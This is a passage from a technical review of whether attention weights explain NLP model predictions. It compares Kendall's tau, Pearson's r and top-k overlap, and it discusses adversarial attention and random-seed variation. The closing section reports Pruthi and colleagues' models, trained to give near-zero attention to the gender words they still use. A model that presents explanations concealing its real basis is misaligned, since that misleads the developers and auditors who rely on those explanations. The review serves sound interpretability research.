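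Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r instead, which uses the scores $a_t$ and $b_t$ themselves and not just their ranks:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson's r is 0.99 here, and "great" supplies about 86 percent of the numerator because its scores are so far above the average in both columns. Swapping method B's scores for "great" and "old" makes its heatmap highlight the wrong word. Pearson's r then falls to −0.16, while tau only moves from −0.43 to −0.52.

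The same arithmetic makes a modest tau hard to interpret. A 19-word sentence, the average length in SST, has 171 pairs of words, and 66 of them include at least one of the four most important words. If attention and gradients agreed perfectly about those four words and ordered the other 15 at random, tau would average 66/171, or 0.39. Jain and Wallace measured 0.38 to 0.40 on SST, which is compatible both with heatmaps that mark exactly the right words and with heatmaps that don't. In a 179-word IMDB review, perfect agreement about four words would give a tau of only 0.04. The measured value was 0.37, so attention and gradients must have agreed to some extent about many less important words.

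Jukić and colleagues also measured how much the choice of statistic matters. They compared four attribution methods, which score the input words of a trained model. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations on the real input with those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these to approximate Shapley values, which credit each word with its average effect over all possible orders of adding the words. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of methods for a BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace's design and for DistilBERT, a compact transformer.

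| Dataset | BiLSTM, tau | BiLSTM, r | DistilBERT, tau | DistilBERT, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| IMDB | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Subjective or objective | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Question types | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Pearson's r is higher than tau in every case, by 0.13 to 0.25, and Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that tau harshly penalises trivial differences. However, r is usually higher than tau even for well-behaved data. For two normally distributed sets of scores, tau equals $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so an r of 0.66 corresponds to a tau of 0.46, and an r of 0.36 to a tau of 0.23. The measured taus are 0.52 and 0.18. The comparison is rough because importance scores are not normally distributed, but much of the gap between r and tau may only reflect their different scales. The seven-word example is a better argument against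 tau than these measurements.

Pearson's r is a problematic measure for attention because it depends on how concentrated the weights are, as well as on their order. Doubling all of a model's attention scores before the softmax would concentrate the weights on fewer words without changing the words' ranking, so Kendall's tau would stay the same but r would change. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 24 considered the values from different methods not directly comparable.

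### Jain and Wallace's reply

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to tau, but they argue that noise alone should not produce two of their results. First, gradients and deletion agreed with each other more closely on average than either did with attention, although noise should lower all three correlations equally. Second, the correlation between attention and deletion was about 0.375 higher with the average encoder than with the BiLSTM.

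This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that tau is low for any two measures because most words don't matter. But the reply works only if every measure orders the unimportant words equally randomly. Gradient times input approximates deletion, so the two may rank words with tiny effects, such as "the" and "of", similarly for the same reason that they rank "great" similarly. Attention could give "great" a high weight just as reliably and order the rest differently. In the seven-word example, a third method with the same ranking as A would have a tau of 1 with A and −0.43 with B, though all three heatmaps might look alike.

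The comparison with the average encoder has a similar weakness. In the earlier notation, deleting word $t$ from a single text changes that model's raw output from $z$ by

$$\frac{\hat\alpha_t}{1-\hat\alpha_t}\,(z - s_t).$$

The attention weight is a factor in the effect of deleting a word, just as it is in the gradient. Attention and deletion should therefore tend to agree even about words that hardly matter, which would raise tau whether or not they agree any better about the important ones.

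The reply fails on SNLI, because gradients and deletion agreed no better with each other than attention did with deletion. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may agree strongly with other measures only on the top few words, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

### Comparing only the top words

An obvious alternative is to compare the words that each measure ranks highest. Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of the top $k$ words that two methods have in common:

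$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

This is close to what their interviewees said they look at. Of the 25, 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

Choosing $k$ is difficult. In the seven-word example, the overlap is 1 for $k = 1$, because both methods put "great" first. For $k = 4$ it is 0.25, because the methods share none of their next three words. For $k = 6$ it rises to 0.83, but two random rankings of seven words would share 0.86 of their top six on average. In general, two random rankings of $n$ words share an average of $k/n$ of their top $k$, so an overlap means little without that baseline.

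Krishna and colleagues applied the measure to an LSTM, a recurrent model, trained on AG News. They set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length, which makes the chance level about 0.25. Plain gradients and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61. But for most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were in exactly the same position in both rankings. Requiring the same position is severe, because if two rankings contain the same 11 words but one has the first word moved to the end, every word changes position and the score is zero.

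Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, ran six attribution methods on a DistilBERT model trained for natural language inference on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that explain each label. For most pairs of methods, agreement rose with $k$. Their measure takes each word that at least one method ranks in its top $k$, finds the share of methods that rank it there, and averages these shares. For two methods the result can't fall below 0.5, even if they have no top word in common, so agreement looks higher than it does in the overlaps above.

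To avoid a fixed $k$, Kamp and colleagues count the peaks in each method's scores, meaning words that score higher than both neighbours and the sentence's average. This gave an average of 4.5 words for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about four. Counting peaks raised the agreement score of gradient times input by 0.10 compared with a fixed $k$ of 1 and by 0.02 compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, but brought no improvement over a fixed $k$ above 5. It is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows a sensible $k$ in advance.

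*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) avoids a fixed number of words in another way. It takes the smallest set of words whose scores add up to a given percentage of the total, repeats this for many percentages, and compares the overlap with chance each time. This suits attention well because the weights already sum to one. A peaked heatmap might need only two words to reach 80 percent, while a flat one might need most of the text.

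### When attribution methods disagree with each other

Even with a better statistic, we would still need to decide what attention should agree with. Neely and colleagues tested whether newer attribution methods offer a better standard than gradient times input and deletion. They applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and LIME to 500 test inputs from each of five datasets, using both a BiLSTM and DistilBERT. LIME masks words at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Because DistilBERT has many sets of attention weights, they used attention rollout to combine them into one score per word.

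The next table shows their average tau for each dataset. It leaves out two pairs of methods that are closely related by construction, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. In the Quora task, the model predicts whether two questions are duplicates.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention with the five methods | BiLSTM, the methods with each other | DistilBERT, attention with the five methods | DistilBERT, the methods with each other |
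|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, the other methods largely identify the same words as important, and attention clearly doesn't match them. This supports Jain and Wallace's reasoning for the kind of task that most of their data came from.

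On SNLI, however, the attribution methods agree slightly less with one another than with attention. With DistilBERT, this is true on four of the five datasets, and there is no difference on the fifth, SST. Rejecting DistilBERT's attention for its low correlations would therefore mean rejecting LIME and DeepLIFT too. The two pairs of related methods agreed more closely, with taus between 0.39 and 0.60.

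In *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues also trained both models with uniform attention. The BiLSTM's accuracy on SNLI was 80.4 percent with uniform weights and 80.7 percent with learned ones, a much smaller difference than the 42 points that Vashishth and colleagues' model lost. The difference is probably small because this BiLSTM passes a summary of each sentence directly to the classifier. The learned weights made almost no difference on the other four datasets either, which limits what their low correlations can prove. For DistilBERT, however, learned weights raised SNLI accuracy from 77.0 to 87.1 percent.

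### Does disagreement mean that a method is wrong?

Neely and colleagues call Jain and Wallace's approach "agreement as evaluation" and argue that researchers should abandon it. They cite low correlations among established methods and cases where similar heatmaps have unrelated rankings. For one SST sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01 because the methods ranked the unimportant words differently.

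They also doubt that one ideal ranking exists. If two words together reveal a contradiction between a premise and a hypothesis, it is unclear which should rank higher. A list of importance scores greatly compresses a model's behaviour, and several different lists may be equally faithful to that behaviour.

Jukić and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a single trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful.

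A low correlation with one importance measure does not by itself show that attention misidentifies the important words, because "importance" has more than one meaning. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either word leaves the probability of positive at 0.95, and deleting both lowers it to 0.50. Deleting "film" always lowers it by 0.01. Leave-one-out importance is then 0 for "great" and 0.01 for "film". The Shapley value of "great" is 0.225, the average of the 0.45 it contributes when added before "wonderful" and the 0 it contributes when added after. The two measures rank "great" and "film" in opposite orders, though both correctly describe the same model.

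A result from Jukić and colleagues suggests that this kind of redundancy is common. They found that the methods agreed less on texts that the model learned easily than on harder ones, the opposite of what they expected. On SST, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for sentences that the model classified correctly after every round of training, and 0.36 for those it got right about half the time. Their explanation is that easy texts contain plenty of evidence for the right label, so small changes to the input barely affect the prediction. They still maintain that a single model should have a single explanation.

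A low correlation is stronger evidence of a flawed method when both methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet on DistilBERT their tau was between 0.04 and 0.18. Different choices of reference input might explain some of the disagreement, but at least one of the two is probably a poor approximation. Attention and gradients don't estimate a shared quantity, so a low tau between them shows that one can't replace the other, but not which of them, if either, is the better guide.

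*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a related argument about correlated words, such as "very" and "good", which jointly convey sentiment. It reports that the word rankings of ten DistilBERT copies, made by adding small random noise, had an average Spearman correlation (another rank correlation) of only 0.64. In 88 percent of neighbouring word pairs, the two words swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That figure was 14.5 percent for copies that differed by fine-tuning, so the noise exaggerates the problem. The experiment also compares different models, whereas Jukić and colleagues make their claim about a single model.

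If agreement is not the right test, another is needed. In 2021 Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022 they suggested that practitioners try several methods and have people check whether the explanations match human intuition. The second proposal is hard to accept as a test of faithfulness because it measures plausibility.

### Using a method designed for input importance

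Bastings and Filippova consider the whole comparison misguided. They observe that in most papers on the subject, the goal is to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods exist for that purpose, and most of them follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe only one step. Researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients might as well use the gradients.

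Convenience is a weak reason to use attention as an explanation, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. A high correlation with gradient importance wouldn't help the case much either, since it would only make attention a substitute for a measure that is already easy to compute.

This argument doesn't depend on tau, so the seven-word example doesn't affect it. Neely and colleagues' results are a more serious problem, because a developer who replaces DistilBERT's attention with an attribution method has to choose one, and the choice greatly affects the ranking. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method. They acknowledge that some are unreliable, and that deletion can change a prediction merely because the shortened text is unlike the training data. They argue that there is no special reason to treat attention as a measure of input importance,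 which could be true even if attention does better than a badly chosen alternative. They still see value in studying what attention does inside a model and in using it to help people do a task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute much of Jain and Wallace's paper, but they call its correlation experiments "convincing" and direct their criticism at the counterfactual weights. Their own experiments cover only binary classification with recurrent models, where Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM results on film reviews also support a low correlation. One can accept the result in that setting without accepting it for natural language inference or for transformers.

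### How recent studies compare attributions

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) still uses correlation, to measure how well attention in one language model predicts the effect of deleting sentences in another, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Among five open models, the median squared Pearson correlation was about 0.005, and the highest for any pair was 0.063. Attention was very similar from model to model, with a median of 0.90, so a model's own attention would probably not predict the effect of deletions much better.

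Still, the near-zero correlation should be interpreted with care, because the deletion effects in Chlenski and colleagues' formula are positive for a push towards "yes" and negative for a push towards "no", while attention can't be negative. If pushes in both directions are equally common, even attention that tracked their size perfectly would have a correlation near zero. The size of the internal change caused by a deletion, which also has no sign, had a median of only 0.065. Jain and Wallace had avoided the sign problem by comparing attention with absolute values.

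Other studies test each method separately. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20 percent of words that a method ranks highest, removes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then does the same with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The method's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so 50 percent is no better than chance. On SST sentences, when words were removed by deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven language models tested. This is a problem for any test that treats gradients as the standard.

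But the result can depend on how the words are removed. On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 percent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words. When they replaced those words with ones from other examples, attention's win rate fell to 42.6 percent, while gradients scored 83.4 percent. For the Qwen model, attention scored about 77 percent with both methods, which makes its result more trustworthy.

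*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 explanation methods by 17 measures on models that process scanned documents. Raw attention was among the four best on faithfulness, together with Integrated Gradients and two deletion-based methods. Gradient times input, which Jain and Wallace had used to judge attention, was among the lowest on most of the measures. Many differences between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Measures that remove parts of the input also favour methods that do the same, though this bias doesn't obviously help attention.

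The measures can also conflict. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that sparse methods such as attention were sometimes better at choosing a few words that preserve the prediction, while a newer gradient-based method was better at finding words whose removal changes it. When several words support the same answer, as "great" and "wonderful" did, keeping just one of them may preserve the prediction, but removing that one may not change it.

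*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses rank correlation for a more modest purpose, to compare 12 methods that trace a model's output to its training examples instead of its input words. Methods agreed closely only with others of the same type. The paper concludes that methods of the same type are partly interchangeable. Correlation can support this conclusion even if no one knows which ranking is right.

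## What an unchanged prediction does and does not show

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations with gradients but argue that the counterfactual weights don't support Jain and Wallace's conclusion. They contend that the adversarial search had so much freedom that it was bound to find different weights that left the prediction unchanged. They also doubt that a prediction has only one explanation, and that weights the model would never compute are a real alternative to those it did.

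### Counting the alternatives

A text of $T$ words has $T$ attention weights. Since they sum to one, only $T-1$ of them can vary independently. A classifier with two labels reduces the attended text to a single number, and keeping that number fixed removes one more degree of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the prediction. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they can always move at least slightly in each direction.

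With $C$ labels there are only $T-C$ such directions, which comes to 11 for a 14-word SNLI premise.

In long texts, the attention weights can change while even the weighted sum of hidden states stays the same, so the classifier receives exactly the same input. Suppose each hidden state consists of 256 numbers, 128 from reading the text forward and 128 from reading it backward. An average summary in the Diabetes dataset has 1,858 words, each with its own attention weight. If the weights must still add up to 1 and all 256 numbers of the weighted sum are fixed, there are at least 1,601 independent ways to change the weights.

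The existence of alternative attention weights that leave a prediction unchanged does not show whether a particular model's attention explains its reasoning. Such alternatives would exist even if the model's own attention weights reflected its reasoning perfectly.

However, the number of directions doesn't determine how far the weights can move. The summaries of patients with diabetes are among the longest texts in the study, yet for them the search mostly found only weights close to the originals. Most texts allow distant weights, so finding them is weak evidence against a heatmap. If a thorough search fails to find them, that is much stronger evidence in the heatmap's favour.

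The argument from degrees of freedom also doesn't apply to the permutation test. A search can target weights that preserve a prediction, but a random shuffle would produce them only by chance. If shuffling sharply peaked weights hardly changes the output, there must be another cause, such as hidden states that all contribute about the same.

### Several explanations for one prediction

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They write that people use attention weights as one explanation of a prediction, not as the only one. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive prediction, a heatmap that highlights one doesn't discredit a heatmap that highlights the other.

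How strongly an unchanged prediction counts against an attention heatmap depends on what the heatmap is supposed to show. If nearly all the weight is on "waste", a reader might conclude that the hidden state there was enough to produce the negative verdict, or that the model couldn't have reached the verdict without it. Different weights that give the same verdict refute the second conclusion but not the first.

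Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their search may uncover other explanations that are also valid, in which case attention would provide sufficient but not exhaustive reasons. They consider this acceptable in some situations and a problem in others, but would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation.

An attention heatmap can mislead readers when it leaves out evidence that would have been enough for the prediction. Suppose a discharge summary mentions both insulin and high blood sugar, but the heatmap highlights only "insulin". A doctor who notices that the insulin was prescribed to the patient's mother might dismiss the prediction, even though the model would have made it from the blood sugar alone.

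Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on how explanation is defined. If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, a second one doesn't invalidate the first, and people should judge whether it is plausible. If the goal is to understand how the model gets from input to output, they agree that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement. They write that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, attention analysis doesn't explain how the model uses its inputs.

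In a later talk with Sarah Wiegreffe about the dispute, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), Sarthak Jain agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but replied that this leaves open whether attention identifies the one the model used. If "great" and "wonderful" would each have been enough for the prediction, but the model used only one of them, a faithful heatmap has to highlight that one.

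### Weights the model would never compute

A trained model computes exactly one set of attention weights for a given text. The counterfactual tests replace these with weights that, as Jain and Wallace concede, might be unlikely under the attention layer's learned parameters. Because the attention layer is trained together with the encoder and the classifier, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that replacing the attention weights breaks the link between these components, and that the claim that attention explains predictions depends on this link.

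In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues add that nobody would rely on counterfactual attention weights as an explanation, since the model doesn't produce them.

This is a good reason not to treat the adversarial heatmap as a rival explanation. The film-review model put its weight on "waste", not "was", when it made its prediction. But the experiment shows that the prediction would have been the same with the weight on "was", however unlikely those weights are. Anyone who claims that the model called the review negative *because* it attended to "waste" still has to account for the unchanged prediction.

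In the joint talk with Wiegreffe, Jain responds by accepting that the proper object of study is the attention mechanism, not a single heatmap, but asks why researchers then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. If individual sets of weights mean little apart from the mechanism that computes them, the objection also counts against the usual way of presenting them.

### Whether anyone can change attention surgically

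Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, agree with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation, but reject the experiments behind that claim. They apply the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This requires a surgical intervention, which changes the suspected cause while holding other relevant variables constant.

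The attention layer receives the results of many earlier calculations. Grimsley and colleagues argue that the experiments hold only some of the relevant variables constant and that surgical interventions on attention are impossible. They conclude that attention can't provide causal explanations "by definition", and recommend that researchers look for non-causal ones, such as mathematical explanations.

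This conclusion from Grimsley and colleagues seems too strong. One of their diagrams has three variables, where A influences B and C, and B also influences C. They accept that a surgical intervention is possible there, and the attention layer has the same structure. The hidden states (A) determine the attention weights (B), and both determine the output (C). Jain and Wallace's counterfactual tests change B while holding A constant. Their gradient measure changes A while holding B constant, which is the intervention Grimsley and colleagues describe for this diagram.

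Such interventions are unusually easy in software, where researchers have more control than any laboratory scientist. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, treats a network's computation graph as its causal graph, so setting an internal variable to a chosen value removes the arrows leading into it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) takes the same approach and points out that a fixed input and a fixed intervention completely determine the resulting activations and the output.

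An intervention doesn't require holding constant the variables through which a cause has its effect. Grimsley and colleagues argue that intervention fails in a larger diagram, where D affects H only through other variables, because one can't hold those variables constant and still change H. But a light switch works by changing the current, so an experimenter who flips it to see whether the lamp comes on has no reason to hold the current constant. The experimenter must instead rule out that flipping the switch affects the lamp by some other route.

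They also object that the output doesn't change smoothly with the attention weights, especially in classification. The predicted label can jump from one value to another, but Jain and Wallace measure changes in the probabilities, which are a smooth function of the weights in these models.

Part of the criticism still holds in a weaker form. Attention weights must sum to one, so changing one weight always changes at least one other. If the weight on "waste" drops from 0.67 to 0.10, the weights on other words must rise by a total of 0.57, and the effect on the output depends on which weights rise. The experiments can therefore isolate the effect of a whole set of weights but not of one weight.

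Interpreting a targeted change that has no effect is harder. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. The hard part is finding the facts that explain its behaviour. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) lists reasons why an intervention can mislead. Later components may compensate for a missing one, and a network may store the same information in several places.

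In Jain and Wallace's models, only the final classifier comes after the attention layer, so it can do little to compensate for changed attention weights. But a recurrent encoder can store the same information at several positions. If moving attention weight away from "waste" leaves the prediction unchanged, the hidden state at that position wasn't necessary for the prediction, but the model may still have used it.

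### Normal variation between random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter's proposed remedies compare trained models with one another, so every set of weights is one that a model computes. The baseline is eight copies of the model trained from different random seeds. An adversarial JSD is notable only if it clearly exceeds the variation between these copies, which it doesn't for patients without diabetes.

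Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (not Sarthak Jain) found a lot of variation in a larger study, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019). They trained ten copies each of recurrent and convolutional models on six of the same classification datasets, and also studied SNLI. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words differed between copies. The Diabetes dataset was again among the least stable. In one example from sentiment analysis, two copies confidently made the same correct prediction while attending to completely different words.

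The size of this effect depends on the measure. Madhyastha and Jain compared the top 20 percent of words using the Jaccard distance, the share of words in either list that aren't in both. If their 40 to 60 percent refers to this distance, two copies still shared 57 to 75 percent of their top words. Two random lists of that size would share about 20 percent.

Gradient importance and LIME varied similarly between copies, so the instability isn't specific to attention. It may even reflect the models accurately, since two copies can make the same prediction by relying on different words, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Madhyastha and Jain assume that a decision should depend on roughly the same factors for every seed. That consistency is desirable in a model, but it doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful.

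They also propose averaging a network's parameters over the course of training as a remedy. In one of their examples, this reduced the divergence between the copies' attention weights by about 60 percent. Averaging makes heatmaps more reproducible, which is useful to anyone who must retrain a model regularly, but a reproducible heatmap can still be wrong about how the model works.

### Training a second model to attend elsewhere

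To find out whether a model could actually produce very different weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter train one. They keep an ordinary model $b$ as a reference and train an adversary $a$ to give the same predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the reference model's, and the second rewards attention weights that differ from the reference model's. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The adversary must use one set of parameters for all the training texts, and the evaluation uses new texts, so it can't tailor its attention weights to each review as the earlier search did.

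The KL divergence can be large enough to matter even though the values of $\lambda$ are small. If the adversary puts all its weight on a word to which the reference model gives one millionth of its weight, the divergence is about 13.8. Multiplied by the $\lambda$ of 0.0008 chosen for IMDB, that comes to 0.011, which is about as large as the whole difference in predictions.

The table gives average results on the test texts for three settings. In the first, $\lambda$ is zero, so the adversary only imitates the predictions. The second has the best F1 among settings with a JSD above 0.4. The third moved the attention furthest.

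| Dataset | Imitation only, TVD / JSD | Selected adversary, TVD / JSD | Furthest adversary, TVD / JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.012 / 0.098 | 0.015 / 0.409 | 0.069 / 0.693 |
| Anaemia | 0.008 / 0.056 | 0.017 / 0.481 | 0.086 / 0.693 |
| SST | 0.032 / 0.075 | 0.036 / 0.514 | 0.047 / 0.653 |
| IMDB | 0.011 / 0.043 | 0.014 / 0.405 | 0.039 / 0.691 |

The selected adversaries were about as accurate as the ordinary models. On IMDB, for instance, the adversary had an F1 of 0.906 and the ordinary model had 0.902. So models can have substantially different attention and still make nearly the same predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets.

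They also call the impression left by the per-text search "a considerable exaggeration" of the effect. For the same size of change in attention, that search changed the predictions far less than their trained adversaries did. In a plain-language summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they write that different weights exist but aren't necessarily as common as others have claimed.

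One IMDB review praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The per-text search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word. The trained adversary could shift the attention only partly and left several words with weights above 0.1. All three models rated the review positive with a score above 0.998.

However, some of the gap between the two methods does not come from attention. A second model does not reproduce the first one's predictions perfectly, even when it is trained only to imitate them. On IMDB, such an imitator had a TVD of 0.011, above the limit of 0.01 that Jain and Wallace set for their search. Moving the attention to a JSD of 0.405 raised the TVD by only 0.003. Changing the attention therefore had little further effect on the predictions, which is closer to Jain and Wallace's account than the raw comparison suggests.

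The drop in F1 varies more between datasets at the largest attention distances. On Diabetes, the adversary whose attention moved furthest had an F1 of 0.643, below the 0.706 of a model with uniform weights. On IMDB, the equivalent adversary scored 0.885. Attention was easiest to manipulate on SST, where uniform weights combined distant attention with similar predictions better than the trained adversaries did.

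The curves are open to interpretation. Jain and Wiegreffe show one in which the predictions change quickly as the attention moves, which would support attention as an explanation. They add that the same curve might equally count against it, because the differences in prediction are small in absolute terms and the variation between seeds is high.

Training a second model also limits what the experiment can show. The adversary has its own encoder and classifier, so it may reach its predictions in a different way, and each heatmap could be faithful to its own model. The experiment shows that a set of predictions doesn't determine the attention behind it, but it can't show that the first model's heatmap misrepresents that model. The per-text edits do examine the original model, but with attention weights that it wouldn't compute.

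### Testing the weights in a word-by-word model

If the adversarial weights are as good an explanation as the originals, they should be equally useful for finding informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter test this with a simple model that processes each word separately, much like the average encoder. They take each text's attention weights from another model, keep them fixed, and train the word-by-word model to classify with them. Because this model processes each word without its neighbours, it does well only if the weights are higher for words that are informative by themselves.

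The table shows its F1 with four sets of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model scored higher with the ordinary BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On Diabetes, its F1 rose from 0.699 to 0.753. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary and capture some of the words' importance that doesn't depend on the model.

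On SST and IMDB, the adversarial weights performed worse than giving every word the same weight, so they had evidently shifted emphasis to words that carry little sentiment. Anaemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to its many positive cases and partly to adversarial weights that stayed closer to the originals.

IMDB is the cleanest comparison because the adversary classified as well as the ordinary model, with an F1 of 0.905, yet its weights gave the simple model an F1 of only 0.700. The Diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary classified less well than the ordinary model, with an F1 of 0.690. Its weights would probably have helped the simple model less even without adversarial training.

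This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights tend to pick out informative words, but it isn't direct evidence that they are faithful, because a word can be informative without being the reason for a particular prediction. The ordinary BiLSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the pattern of weights might carry information about the prediction, as it did in Bai and colleagues' experiment with meaningless tokens.

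The failure of the adversarial weights also supports both sides. The original heatmaps are better guides to which words are useful than the adversarial ones, so the two aren't interchangeable. But the failure also means that a BiLSTM can classify reviews very well while its heatmap highlights words of little use. A developer couldn't detect this from the model's accuracy and would need something like the word-by-word test.

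### Adversaries for question answering and inference

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries only for binary classification. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the procedure on seven of Jain and Wallace's classification datasets and tried to extend it to bAbI and SNLI. It worked to varying degrees on the classification datasets. AG News, where learned weights hardly matter, was the easiest to manipulate, with a JSD of 0.664 at a TVD of 0.009. The JSD was only 0.194 for tweets about drug reactions.

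Wen and colleagues report that the method didn't seem to produce different attention weights on question answering and inference, although the per-text search did find very different weights for bAbI and SNLI examples. The search can move the weight from one occurrence of "garden" to another in a single story, but a trained model needs a rule that works for every story and question.

The result fits models in which the question or hypothesis reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, because an adversary can't change those weights freely without losing that information.

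Wen and colleagues also report this result in only one sentence, without scores or the values of $\lambda$ they tried, so a better-tuned adversary might succeed.

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the model's output, and checked whether higher-ranked states carry more. For ordinary BiLSTMs with additive attention, the rankings by attention and by information had an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.92. Adversarial training lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.09 on the classification datasets, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that attention is robust.

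This result and the word-by-word test together allow a less reassuring interpretation. The adversary's attention still goes to hidden states that are informative about the output, but the words at those positions are often poor guides to the label. This would happen if the encoder had moved the information to the positions that receive attention. The weights would then correctly identify the useful hidden states, but a heatmap drawn over the words would be misleading.

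### Models that hide the words they use

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give little attention to chosen words while still using those words in their predictions. The models compute these attention weights themselves, so the objection to editing weights after training doesn't apply.

In one task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. More than 80 percent of the surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues increased the imbalance by removing most female surgeons and male physicians. The words to hide were gender indicators such as "she" and "Mr". In a second task, the model identifies the person's gender, and the labels depend only on the pronouns in the text.

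One of the other two tasks was to classify the sentiment of a review sentence followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the words to hide were the whole review sentence. The other was to predict admissions from reference letters that end with the student's rank and percentile, and the words to hide were the rank and percentile. The table shows the BiLSTM results for the strongest manipulation and, in brackets, the share of attention on the words to hide.

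| Task | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Admission | 74.7% | 77.5% (4.9%) | 74.2% (under 0.01%) |

The gender task is the clearest case. A model without access to the pronouns is 63.3 percent accurate. The manipulated model gets everything right, so it must be using the pronouns, although it gives them practically no attention. The manipulation also succeeded on the occupation task. It was less successful on sentiment, where accuracy fell by about 16 points, and on admissions, where the manipulated model did no better than one without the rank and percentile. With BERT, a transformer, the manipulation succeeded on all four tasks.

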